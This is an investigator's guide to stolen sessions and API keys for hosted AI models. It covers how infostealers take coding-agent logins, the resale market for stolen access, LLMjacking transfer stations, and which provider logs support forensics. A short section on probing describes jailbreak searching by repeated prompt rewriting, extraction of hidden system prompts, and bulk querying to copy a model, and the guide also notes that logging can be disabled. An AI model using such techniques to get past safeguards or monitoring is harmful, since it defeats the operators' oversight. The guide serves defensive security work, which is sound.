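# Investigating stolen sessions and probing of deployed AI models

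## Sessions, tokens and the parties to an investigation

Most people use large AI models over the internet, through an account with the company that runs the model. Anyone who takes over that account, or a device where its owner is signed in, can use the model in the owner's name. Some intruders only want to use the model for free, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Others probe the system, querying it to learn what it can reach, where its safeguards fail or how to copy it. Investigators of either need to combine records from the device, the sign-in system and the company that runs the model. Much of the difficulty comes from how web services keep track of who has signed in.

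### From password to session token

An employee opens a hosted AI assistant at work. The employer uses single sign-on, in which one central system, the identity provider, signs staff in to every service and records each sign-in. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, describes the usual sequence. The browser requests a page from the AI service, which redirects it to the identity provider. The identity provider looks up its policy for that service and asks the employee to sign in, here with a password and a second factor such as a code from a phone. Once the employee has supplied both, it issues a signed statement of who has signed in and when. The browser passes this statement to the AI service, which checks the signature and lets the employee in.

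The service then starts a session, the period in which it treats that browser as already signed in. It generates a secret, the session token, and sends it to the browser, usually as a cookie. The browser attaches the token to every later request. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes possession of this secret the sole basis for continuing a session. Sessions exist for convenience, but that convenience also matters for security, because people who must present their credentials repeatedly find workarounds that defeat the purpose of asking for them.

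Replay exploits this. An intruder copies the token, typically with an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, tokens and files and sends them to its operator), and loads it into a browser on another machine. Because the token is valid, the AI service has no reason to send the browser back to the identity provider's sign-in page, where the intruder would need a password and a second factor. Microsoft says in its guidance on investigating token theft that replay works "even if that user has satisfied multifactor authentication". Guessing a token is impractical, since NIST requires at least 64 bits from an approved random generator. A valid token in the wrong hands is therefore almost certainly a copy, and the investigator can start looking for where someone copied it.

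An investigator who reads only the identity provider's log can miss a stolen session. NIST notes that the session at the identity provider and the session at the service begin and end independently. If the intruder replays the AI service's own cookie, the identity provider is not involved and may record nothing new, so its log may still show only one successful sign-in, completed with a second factor. A copied identity-provider session leaves more evidence, because the intruder can use it to obtain fresh tokens for one service after another. These requests can appear as non-interactive sign-ins, which happen without the user typing anything, and Microsoft advises immediate attention to unfamiliar ones.

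Browser makers have a partial remedy in device-bound session credentials, which keep a cryptographic key on the user's device and require the browser to prove that it holds the key. A copied cookie therefore fails on other devices. Okta, a company that sells sign-in systems, wrote in August 2026 that Chrome 145 for Windows could support the method but that each website still had to implement its side. The method does little against an intruder who works through the victim's own machine.

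### Cookies, signed tokens, refresh tokens and API keys

"Token" covers several things that behave differently once someone has stolen them. Typical values look like this, though every service sets its own.

| Credential | Lifetime | Where it sits | How it ends early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Until logout or a timeout | The browser's cookie store | The service drops the session from its records |
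| JSON web token | Often minutes to an hour, sometimes months or more | Browser cookies or local storage | Often it cannot; the service waits for it to expire |
| Refresh token | Longer than the tokens it renews | A cookie, a credential file or the system keychain | The issuer refuses to exchange it |
| API key | Indefinite, unless a policy or its creator sets a limit | A configuration file or environment variable | The owner deletes it |

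A well-made session cookie holds a random string with no meaning of its own. The service looks the string up in a central record to find out whose session it is, and can end the session by changing that record.

A JSON web token carries its own contents under a cryptographic signature, so any server with the right key can check it without consulting a central database. This makes the token fast to check but hard to revoke. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access and identity tokens last no more than an hour, and concede that revoking all of one user's access tokens can be nearly impossible technically in a distributed system. Okta searched a batch of infostealer data released in August 2026 and found that most of the JSON web tokens in it lasted between a few minutes and an hour, while others can stay valid for months or years.

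Investigators can often read these tokens. Many contain their times of issue and expiry, and the fields that Galluzzo and Regenscheid require include the time of the last real sign-in. A token issued on Thursday that records a sign-in on Monday suggests that someone or something kept the session alive in between. Encryption hides these fields, but an intruder can still replay an encrypted token without reading it. Okta found 2,937 encrypted tokens in the same data, most of them from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

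A refresh token is a longer-lived secret that a program can exchange for new short-lived access tokens without the user's involvement. Both tokens may remain valid long after the user has left, so NIST forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present. Activity at three in the morning may therefore come from an intruder or from a program that the user left running.

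Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on a developer's computer, rely heavily on stored logins of this sort. OpenAI's *Authentication*, the sign-in guide for its agent Codex, explains that Codex caches login details in a plaintext file or in the operating system's credential store and refreshes its tokens automatically. The guide also explains how to copy that file to a second machine that has no browser. The file is worth stealing because a copy is enough to act as the user on another machine. But since developers may also copy it themselves, a login on an unfamiliar machine is weak evidence of theft until someone has asked the developer.

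Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stores the login for its agent Claude Code in the encrypted keychain on a Mac, and on Linux in a file that only the user's account can read. The file permission keeps out other users of the computer, but malware running under the user's account can still read the file. Anthropic also offers a token for automated jobs that lasts a year.

An API key is a fixed secret that lets a program call a model and bills the account that owns the key. Using it requires no sign-in or second factor. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* allows keys with no expiry date unless an organisation has set a maximum lifetime. Owners can limit the damage from a stolen key by setting spending caps and listing permitted network addresses in advance, as Okta mentions. A key identifies an account, and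 a team may share one key among a dozen people and programs, so the key alone seldom shows who made a request.

Revoking one credential does not necessarily revoke the others. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions* covers browsers, phones and desktop applications, and describes a separate setting for removing Claude Code's tokens. API keys must be deleted one by one.

### Fixed and behavioural indicators

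An indicator of compromise is an observable trace that suggests an intrusion. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, ranks the types of indicator by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Fixed values that a computer can match exactly rank lowest. A file hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, identifies one malicious program very precisely, but the attacker can evade detection by recompiling the program. Network addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace. The attacker's tools and working habits rank highest, and are the least precise indicators but the most durable.

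The ranking fits stolen sessions well. An address is an especially poor guide because the tools that intruders use to load stolen cookies often let them choose a proxy, a relay that replaces their address with its own. Okta notes that this defeats alarms for "impossible travel", meaning two sign-ins too far apart for anyone to have made the journey in the time between them. The purpose of a session is harder to disguise. If a browser session changes device halfway through and then starts requesting every document the account can open, that sequence is a behavioural indicator that remains even if the intruder changes address. It is ambiguous, though, because an employee with a new laptop and a deadline can produce much the same trace.

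Fixed indicators are still useful because attackers do not always change them, and a defender who learns of a bad address today can search last month's logs for it if the logs still exist. Behavioural indicators take far more effort to find. In January 2023, Paine and colleagues counted about 5.5 million file hashes in one open collection, compared with 631 attacker groups with known habits. They say the exact trade-off between durability and precision still needs research, so the ranking is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measurement. Even a match with a known malicious server may mislead if the server is a hijacked machine that still handles legitimate traffic.

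### Three kinds of probing

The simplest kind of probing tests what a credential can reach, since an intruder who has just bought a token may not know. He can send a trivial prompt to see whether it works, request a list of available models, look for a spending limit, and try any files or tools connected to the account. The results depend on the type of credential. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's one-year token can only be used to make model requests and cannot fetch the account's connectors to other services. A full chat session may also expose old conversations and connected tools. Some accounts also give access to models with looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individual members of its programme for verified cyber defenders would have to adopt passkeys or security keys and shorter sessions from June 2026. A stolen session from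 that group could be worth much more to an intruder than the usage charges he avoids.

A second kind searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. When the model refuses a request, the prober rewrites it and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times and perhaps with another program doing the rewriting. A stolen account suits this work because the provider suspects the account's owner first.

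Extraction aims to take something out of the system. The target may be the hidden instructions a company has given its assistant, or data the model can reach, such as documents in the workspace. It may also be the model's abilities, which the prober copies by collecting answers in bulk and training another model on them. Extracting the hidden instructions may take only a handful of prompts, but copying abilities takes a great many, which gives the prober a good reason to spread the prompts over many accounts.

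Owners do all of these things too. Developers test their own keys, and companies hire people to attack their own assistants, so evidence of probing does not establish who did it.

### What the customer and the provider can see

The customer and the provider usually both investigate. The customer is the person or organisation whose account the intruder used, and the provider is the company that runs the model.

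A customer organisation can examine the device for malware and suspicious outgoing connections. It can also check the identity provider's records for sign-ins from unexpected places, newly registered devices and added second factors, all of which are on Microsoft's checklist. It may get little from the AI service. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a record of administrative actions such as creating API keys, which is useful if the intruder created a new key. The session lists in users' settings contain less information. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* explains that its list is unavailable to accounts linked to an organisation's single sign-on, and that the list omits Codex command-line sessions and sessions that have recently ended. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* explains that the "Updated" time can mark either the last use or a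 policy change, so it does not prove that anyone used the session at that moment.

The provider sees the traffic of all its customers. It can notice one address being used for forty accounts, or the same peculiar prompt arriving from otherwise unrelated accounts. Its classifiers may also have put safety flags on prompts or responses that look like misuse. Okta reports that some providers already respond to what they find by logging affected users out and removing the payment cards from their accounts. But the provider cannot directly see the infected laptop, and it may not know that the employee was on a plane when the requests came in.

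When an API key is stolen, the customer and the provider each hold only part of the evidence. The intruder calls the model from his own machine, so the requests never cross the customer's network, and the customer may learn of them only from the bill. The provider sees a valid key on an account in good standing. The customer knows that none of its machines use the address the requests came from, while the provider knows that a dozen other customers' keys have been used from the same address. Either fact alone is merely odd, but together they suggest that the keys were stolen.

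Galluzzo and Regenscheid assign token issuance and infrastructure logging to the provider, session management and application logging to the customer, and incident response to both. They add that in many real cases of token compromise, account activity monitoring and the provider's logs were the only means of detection. Their draft would require providers to make information about token logs available to federal customers. For other customers, access to this information depends on their contracts and what the provider chooses to offer. A third party may also be involved if a company uses Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, because sign-in then happens on that platform and under its access rules.

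The work starts before any incident, when both parties decide which logs to keep. Investigators later detect suspicious activity, reconstruct the order of events, judge whether the owner or an intruder was responsible, and end the access. The order of these steps can vary. Microsoft's example puts containment before gathering information, but Microsoft acknowledges that collecting details about the attacker sometimes matters more than responding immediately. It also tells investigators to repeat the search until they have found the affected accounts and devices and stopped the attack.

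## How logins to AI services are stolen and sold

Theft of an AI login usually starts with an ordinary malware infection. One stealer log that Okta examined came from a Windows user in Israel who had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game *Hearts of Iron IV*. The copy contained the infostealer Remus, and the log included the user's ChatGPT session data.

Criminals also use AI tools as bait. EclecticIQ, a threat intelligence company, found fake installation pages for Claude Code and Google's Gemini. Malware from these pages collected credentials and let its operators run commands on victims' machines. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* cites the security firm Huntress, which counted roughly 7,100 downloads of a fake Claude installer and at least 29 compromised organisations before Anthropic removed the page.

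The infected machine may be an employee's own computer. According to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), the cloud security company Wiz found malware in files posing as Roblox and as an add-on for the game Valorant. Wiz took this as a sign that attackers target developers' personal computers, which often have weaker protection. If an employee has signed in to a work account on a personal computer, an investigator who checks only company laptops may miss the infection.

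### Collection rules

An infostealer follows a list of rules about where to look and what to copy. A rule can specify folders, file names, extensions and databases, as well as how deep to search and how large a file to take, according to *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* by Rubín, who leads a research team at Gen Digital, the company behind the Norton and Avast antivirus products. A rule for Codex might tell the malware to find a folder named .codex in the user's home directory and copy every small text file in it.

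Many stealers download their rules for which files to collect from the operator's server. When a new coding agent becomes popular, the operator can add its folder to the rules, and computers infected weeks earlier will start sending its files. The operator does not have to rebuild the malware or infect anyone again. Rubín adds that not every stealer works this way, and that some tools store data in a form that needs its own decryption or parsing.

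Logins stored in a browser are harder to steal than those an agent keeps in a plaintext file. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which encrypts sensitive data in Chrome so that other programs cannot easily read it. Okta says stealer developers quickly found ways around it, but this took them some effort.

Warden Stealer, which some reports write as WardenStealer, shows how quickly AI tools can become targets. Its developers have advertised it for rent on underground forums since August 2026. Krejsa and Rubín, in *Warden Stealer*, found that the original advertisement did not mention AI agents and that only some copies collected the agents' files, which suggested that individual customers had written their own collection rules. On 29 September the developers announced version 1.9, which made collecting AI coding agents' tokens an official feature. What the malware takes still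 varies greatly between customers' copies, so identifying it as Warden Stealer does not tell an investigator what was stolen. The copy's configuration is a better guide, provided the operator has not changed it since the theft.

The developers of Aoki made a similar change. According to a report of 15 October by the security company Symantec, summarised by Coker (2026) in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, early versions of Aoki targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest also copies a Claude settings file, Claude and ChatGPT cookies, two Codex configuration files, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. Symantec does not know who is behind it, though the long list of cryptocurrency targets suggests a financial motive. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) adds that Aoki sorts this material into a folder named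 AISessions. Boero (2026), in *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*, reports that Check Point Research, also in October, identified a stealer that targets the same services, which it calls Aokigahara. Aoki and Aokigahara may be the same program.

A stealer can also take AI data without having a specific rule for it. Apostol's *Infostealer Evolves to Target AI Agents, OpenClaw Configurations* describes a case that Hudson Rock found in early 2026, in which a broad file-grabbing routine took a victim's entire configuration for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. A tool's absence from a stealer's rules is therefore only weak evidence that the malware did not take the tool's files.

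### What a coding agent's folder may hold

The most obvious thing to steal is the cached login. Rubín points out that a stolen login works only as long as the service's controls allow, so having the file does not guarantee lasting access.

The folder may also give a thief access to other systems. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools such as databases and code repositories. Its configuration files can contain API keys and other login details for those tools. A thief may be able to use these to read a company's source code or support tickets without using the AI account. But some connections rely on short-lived credentials, storage protected by the operating system, or the user approving each sign-in. The configuration file may be of little use for those connections.

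Developers ask agents to review code, interpret error logs and summarise internal documents, and sometimes paste passwords or keys into the conversations. Rubín warns that the saved transcripts can give an attacker the structure of a codebase, its known problems, the security tools in use and the names of people on the project. An attacker might otherwise need days to gather all this. The folder may also record the subscription type, billing status and usage limits, which helps criminals pick out valuable accounts.

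A thief who copied a transcript can still read it after the login is revoked. An investigator who finds that a stealer took an agent's folder therefore has to read the local history to learn which other secrets and projects the theft exposed.

Encrypting the folder helps only if the malware cannot get the key. Some applications store the key beside the data. Others decrypt the data for any program running under the user's account, which is how infostealers usually run.

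### How common this is

Gen Digital has published the largest figures. Its products detected infostealers among more than 3.3 million users in the first half of 2026, and among more than 500,000 every month. These totals include all infostealers, many of which may not target AI tools. The company's Windows products detected two that do, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of users over three months. Amatera targets data from the coding assistants Cline and Continue, while Remus targets Claude, Cursor and OpenCode.

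Rubín states that these numbers count detections, not successful infections. Antivirus software may have stopped the malware before it copied anything. The figures also exclude computers without Gen Digital's products, some of which will have lost data without anyone noticing. The telemetry is good evidence that stealers with AI rules are in wide circulation, but it is not enough to determine how many logins were stolen, or even to set a firm upper or lower limit.

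Gen Digital also saw more than 5,000 samples of Warden Stealer in a 30-day period, when it was still using its own name for the malware, CallbackBeaver. The number of samples is a poor guide to the number of victims, because the malware's developers keep altering the program to evade detection and each altered copy can count as a new sample. SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen credentials, has a more relevant figure of over 130,000 unique Warden Stealer infections since August 2026. InternetUA took this figure from other news outlets and does not explain how SpyCloud counted the infections or how many of the infected machines had an AI login on them.

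In Wiz's data, AI platforms accounted for about 5% of the secrets that stealers took, and most of those were OpenAI API keys. Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounted for 46% and Google Cloud for 13%. The 5% figure probably understates the exposure of AI services, because some AWS credentials can also call the models on Amazon Bedrock.

### Okta's study of one free dump

Okta examined 7 gigabytes of stealer logs that someone released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Sellers give away such samples to attract subscribers. The dump contained 5,871 folders, each from one infected machine, and the machines were in 162 countries.

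Okta's researchers searched the files for text in the format of known session tokens and keys, using their own search patterns and TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets in files. They then counted the unique tokens and checked which had an expiry date later than the day of the release, but did not try to log in with them. The results for some of the main AI providers follow.

| Provider | Unique tokens | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 | Machines |
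|---|---|---|---|
| Google (all services) | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft (all services) | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon (all services) | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 26 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one sign-in for all their services. A stolen Google cookie may give access to Gemini, but its owner may only ever have used Gmail. Okta concluded that the majority of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, but Google's tokens alone were on 71% of them, and the evidence for a majority is much weaker without Google. Anthropic's tokens were on 7% of the machines, and this figure is more informative because people create Anthropic accounts to use Claude.

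The unexpired column probably overstates how many tokens would have worked. A stolen cookie keeps its original expiry date even if the user logs out or the provider ends the session early. An employer may also accept connections only from its own network addresses. Of the Anthropic tokens, 29% were unexpired, compared with 94% of the Google tokens. Okta does not explain the gap, which could just as easily come from different cookie lifetimes as from anything the companies did about theft.

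OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted its encrypted tokens separately. Between those and the 555 readable JSON web tokens that Okta linked to AI services, 1,843 tokens were unexpired. Even expired tokens can be useful to criminals because they may contain personal details. Of all the JSON web tokens in the dump, not just those for AI services, 17.7% contained a name, email address or phone number in plain text.

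The search also found 24 still-valid API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. TruffleHog can check whether a key works by calling the provider, so this is probably firmer evidence than an expiry date. That is a small number for nearly six thousand machines, but a single key with no spending limit can be very expensive for its owner.

Okta sells a product that looks for hijacked sessions, and the study recommends it, so the company has a reason to make the problem look large. Including every Google cookie in a table of AI tokens makes it look larger, though Okta discloses what the figures cover. One free dump is also a poor basis for estimating the whole market, because sellers may well keep their best logs for paying customers.

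### Packages, servers and the AI service itself

Some thieves get developers to install the malicious code themselves. The package codexui-android let users control Codex remotely through a web page. It was a working product with about 27,000 downloads a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Eriksen's post for the security company Aikido, *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, reports that the package also secretly stole users' AI login tokens.

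Whenever the program started, hidden code ran before anything else. It looked for Codex's login file, scrambled the contents with a simple cipher and sent them to an outside server. If the transfer failed, the program suppressed the error. The file contained an access token, a refresh token, an identity token and the account's identifier. According to Eriksen, the refresh token does not expire, so whoever received it could keep using the account unnoticed.

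A careful developer could have missed the extra code because it was only in the version published on npm, not in the project's source on GitHub. The server that received the logins had "sentry" in its name, like the error-reporting service the package also used, and its traffic looked like routine reports. Two Android apps from the package's developer also installed the latest version of the package and passed on the login of any user who signed in to Codex through them.

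It is not settled who added the code. After Aikido asked for comment, the developer wrote that they had lost access to their npm account, then deleted this and posted a statement that did not address the findings. Eriksen treats the developer as the thief. The server's name and the internal code of the developer's own apps both contain the unusual word "anyclaw", which supports that view. An intruder could have chosen the same word to cast suspicion on the developer, but that seems less likely.

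Other packages spread on their own. Shai-Hulud infects the code a developer publishes, which spreads it to the people who install that code. By September 2026 it was searching 469 locations for credentials, including the configuration of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

Thieves also take keys from servers, without involving an employee's device. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* (2026) describes an automated campaign that stole more than 50,000 credentials, including keys for AI platforms, from over 19,000 victims. The security company linked the affected systems to more than 400 organisations. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) explains that the attacker checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes, which reveal sites within minutes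 of their launch. The attacker then tested whether each site used Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. If the server was unpatched, a single request exploiting a known flaw made it run the attacker's code, which copied its environment variables and credential files, including API keys.

ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9–19 November 2026, about a year after the flaw became public. Patching the server fixes the flaw but does not cancel keys the attacker has already copied. An investigator who checks only laptops and sign-in records will find no trace of such a theft.

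A flaw in the AI service could also expose logins. For example, a caching error could make the service send one user's session data to another, while the first user's device and the employer's sign-in records would both look normal. The provider would have to find the cause in its own systems, and it would probably see many affected customers at once. An investigator therefore needs positive evidence of an infostealer before blaming one, such as malware on a device or the victim's data in a stealer log.

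### The resale market

A stealer log contains far more than most buyers want. Okta found software that sorts through logs in bulk and lets users pick out session tokens for AI services. VOLTA, a stealer that appeared in reports in November 2026, does some of this work itself. It uses several language models to estimate what each victim's data is worth and sends the assessment to its operator on Telegram, according to The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026).

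Different people often write the malware, infect the machines and use the stolen accounts. Three stealers, Lumma C2, RedLine and Vidar, were behind 85.7% of the incidents in Wiz's data, and criminals can rent such malware for as little as a few hundred dollars a month. Sellers then offer the stolen logins in forums and Telegram channels. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes vendors who offer round-the-clock customer support, bulk discounts and money-back guarantees. Guarantees are useful because a stolen login can stop working as soon as the owner logs out. The first suspicious prompt can come several months and several sales after the infection, and the person who sent it may know nothing about the infected machine.

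LLMjacking turns this access into money. In its simplest form, a buyer opens a stolen session and uses up the victim's subscription. *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that this happened to Claude accounts in the summer of 2026. Larger operations resell access to many customers at once. *Token Jacking* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes these resellers, which are called transfer stations. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces.

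A transfer station relays its customers' requests to AI companies. Customers buy credits and send requests to the station's server, which forwards each request using one of the station's many real API keys and returns the answer. Open-source programs such as new-api and one-api handle the billing and rotate the keys, so customers may not notice when a key stops working. Some customers are developers who want a cheaper service or live where the AI company does not sell its own. Unit 42 warns that others may collect leading models' answers to train competing models.

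Reselling full-price access at a discount loses money, so many operators use stolen credentials. Okta's earlier research covered cheap AI services that rely on fake sign-ups instead, so a transfer station's address in the logs does not prove that the key was stolen. When a station does use a stolen key, the prompts sent with it may come from many unrelated people. The logs will show the station's address for all of them, and the prompts probably won't reveal one person's intentions.

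A privileged developer account is worth more to these operators than a single key. Unit 42 says such an account lets an attacker create new keys, switch on additional models, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. It may also let them turn off logging, which deprives investigators of evidence.

Losses can grow before anyone notices, because AI companies often bill after use and set no default spending limit. Unit 42 has dealt with cases in which attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges. Okta lists three recent losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organisation after the theft of an API key, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. The two figures near $1 million may refer to the same incident, so adding them could count it twice. Companies also publicise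 their worst cases, so these amounts don't show the typical loss.

In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that LLMjacking could, in the worst case, cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. InternetUA repeated the figure in November 2026, but models, prices and usage limits have changed a great deal since 2024, so it is not a reliable estimate of what a stolen key costs a victim today.

Victims may have to pay for charges made with their keys, and Unit 42 says they have very little recourse to recover the money. However, PYMNTS reports that Anthropic refunded confirmed fraudulent charges to owners of stolen Claude accounts, so victims have reason to ask their provider for a refund.

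## Which logs to keep before an incident

Suppose a company learns in November that someone copied an employee's Claude login in July. Its investigator will want to know whose credential the intruder used, from which device, which model they called, what they sent, what came back, and what data the model accessed for them. The answers are spread across logs run by different organisations, and some of those logs exist only if somebody turned them on before July.

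| Log | What it can answer | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Device security records | Which programs ran, and whether malware read the browser's cookies or an agent's folder | Anything the intruder did from his own machine |
| Identity provider | Who signed in, when, from where and with which second factor | Use of a copied cookie that never returns to the sign-in page |
| Network and VPN records | Which company machine contacted which address, and how much it sent | The text inside encrypted traffic |
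| Management log | Which user, role or key called which service, when and from which address | Prompts and responses |
| Invocation log | What the user sent and what the model returned | The person behind a shared key |
| Agent tool calls | Which files, databases and commands the model used | Local activity that never reached the provider |
| Safety flags | Which prompts or responses a classifier marked as possible misuse | Misuse that resembles ordinary work |
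| Billing and usage | How much model use the provider charged to each account | Who used the model, and for what |

Tool calls have their own row because a prompt alone rarely shows what data an intruder obtained. For example, a request to summarise last week's complaints looks innocent, but the tool call that follows may show the database, the query and the 4,000 customer records returned.

Billing records are crude, but providers need them to charge their customers, so they usually exist even where nobody prepared for an incident.

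### Calls without their contents

AWS records model calls and their text in separate logs. CloudTrail, its management log, records the role that made a request to Amazon Bedrock, the time, the cloud region and the model. It also records the length of the prompt and response in tokens, meaning the word fragments a model reads and writes, not login tokens. In a case from AWS's guide to CloudTrail investigations, an intruder sent 944 tokens and received 126, or roughly 700 words in and fewer than 100 out. Those counts can't distinguish a request to summarize a page of stolen text from a long jailbreak attempt that the model refused.

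Only a separate feature, model invocation logging, records prompts and responses on Bedrock. If the customer had not turned it on before the incident, AWS tells the investigator to note that the text is unrecoverable and to turn the feature on now. The customer then cannot directly establish whether the intruder put patient records or card numbers through the model. Unauthorised processing of such data may legally oblige the customer to notify someone.

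Token counts are more useful when totaled for each key. If someone is copying a model's abilities, a key's total output may jump from one week to the next. The totals probably won't reveal someone extracting an assistant's hidden instructions, because that takes too few prompts to stand out from the day's normal traffic.

Other CloudTrail fields help trace the credential. When a program on a rented server makes the call, the record can include the server's identifier, which leads the investigator to the machine that leaked the credential. Another field appears only when an AWS service made the request on the customer's behalf, so its absence suggests someone used the credential directly. AWS also recommends monitoring every region, including ones the company does not use, because intruders move to regions with weaker controls.

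An intruder with privileged access may turn off logging, so it is safer to copy logs immediately to a separate account that ordinary administrators cannot change, and to send an alert whenever someone changes the logging settings.

Microsoft makes a similar distinction for Copilot, the assistant in its office software. In June 2026 it published a playbook for investigating AI incidents, which TechInformed summarised. The audit log holds the user's identity, the time, the service and the resources Copilot accessed, but Microsoft warns that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." Investigators have to look for the text in eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding legal evidence, or in DSPM for AI, which tracks sensitive data in AI use.

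Copilot's log is still more informative than a bare record of calls because it lists the files, emails and calendar items that an interaction referenced. Without reading any prompts, an investigator can work out much of what an intruder could have seen. But this takes preparation and money, since the playbook's workflow requires four Microsoft security products, and Azure AI, where companies build their own applications, has separate logs. Some agents also let people use them without signing in, so even a complete log may not contain the user's name.

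### What providers let customers export

Businesses on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can get their logs in two ways. The simpler is an export that an owner of the organisation requests from the settings page. Anthropic emails a link to the past 180 days of events, which works for 24 hours. The columns include the network address, a device identifier and the user agent (the text a browser or program sends to describe itself), though any of these may be blank. Chats appear only as identifiers, without titles or contents.

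The organisation's primary owner can separately export the chats, and the audit log records when each export starts and finishes. Companies would benefit from an alert on these exports, since an intruder in the primary owner's session could use the same function to take all the chats.

The second way is the Compliance API, which lets the customer's own software collect records continuously. Its main log is the Activity Feed, which covers sign-ins, chats, files, projects and administrative changes. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, an event normally becomes available within a minute and stays available for six years. With few exceptions, recording begins only when the organisation first enables the API, so a company that enables it after finding an intruder will have little record there of what the intruder did before then. On Claude Enterprise, it can still use the 180-day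 export.

How a customer's staff reach the model determines whether the customer can retrieve the text. The table's information comes from Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* for Anthropic's own services and from AWS for Bedrock. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work.

| How the company uses Claude | Record of activity | Prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat on Claude Enterprise | Activity Feed | Yes, until the retention policy or the user deletes them |
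| Claude Code or Cowork on a user's machine, through Claude Enterprise | Activity Feed | Yes, for six years by default |
| The company's own programs, with an API key | Activity Feed, for administrative and resource events | No |
| Claude Code, with an API key | Activity Feed, for administrative and resource events | No |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | CloudTrail | Only if invocation logging was on |

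Logging is weakest for API keys, because the Compliance API returns no prompts or responses for requests made with them. For some actions, the Activity Feed records the key's identifier and the caller's network address and user agent, but a customer should not assume that it records every model request. OpenAI's audit log for its API platform is also a management log, recording administrative actions.

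A company can save its own copies by sending all its programs' requests through a gateway, a server that stores each prompt and response before passing it on. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also lists a beta feature that exports traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what software does, to a service that the customer chooses. Records made on the customer's side miss an intruder who calls the model from his own machine with a copied key, because his requests never pass through the gateway. If the company also restricts the key to the gateway's network address, those direct requests will fail, which makes the gateway a much better source of evidence.

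Even Claude Enterprise transcripts are incomplete. They include the user's prompts, the model's answers and the tool calls, but Anthropic leaves out images, the model's thinking, tool definitions and the configuration of MCP servers. The investigator can see which tools an intruder used but not which others were available. A dated copy of each agent's tool configuration would fill this gap with little effort. Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud do not appear in the Compliance API.

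### Identifiers, clocks and retention

To join two logs, an investigator needs something that appears in both. Anthropic suggests matching its user identifier to the identity provider's, its network addresses to VPN and device logs, and its user agents to the company's device inventory. It recommends the user identifier over the email address as the main link, because the identifier stays the same when the email address changes.

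Suppose the Activity Feed shows an employee's account creating a chat at 14:03 from an unfamiliar IP address, using Chrome on Windows. The VPN log shows her laptop connected from Lisbon all afternoon, and the inventory lists that laptop as a Mac. The identity provider recorded one sign-in that day, at 08:55. These records suggest that a second machine was using her account without a new sign-in, though it could be her own computer at home.

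Neither Anthropic's export nor the actor fields in the Activity Feed include an identifier for the signed-in session. If an intruder replays an employee's cookie while she is working, both appear under the same user identifier. The investigator has to separate them by address, user agent and, in the 180-day export, device identifier. A user agent is easy to fake, and an intruder might also copy the device identifier along with the browser's data, depending on how the service assigns it.

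Accurate times matter because many of these identifiers are temporary. A VPN can give the same address to one employee at 14:00 and to another at 14:10, so a clock that is ten minutes slow can implicate the wrong person. The error can be several hours if one system records local time and another records UTC. Companies should synchronise their clocks, convert times to UTC in the combined record and keep the original values.

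Columns with the same name can also record different things. In Anthropic's 180-day export, "created_at" is the time the system wrote the log entry, while in the Activity Feed it is the time the activity occurred. The difference is probably small on most days, but it can matter when an investigator is ordering events to the second.

The log with the shortest retention period limits what investigators can learn from the combined records. A company that keeps the Activity Feed for six years and its identity provider's log for 30 days can still list in November what the account did in July, but it cannot check who signed in or how. Device records should ideally go back further than the AI logs, because the device may have been infected months before the first misuse.

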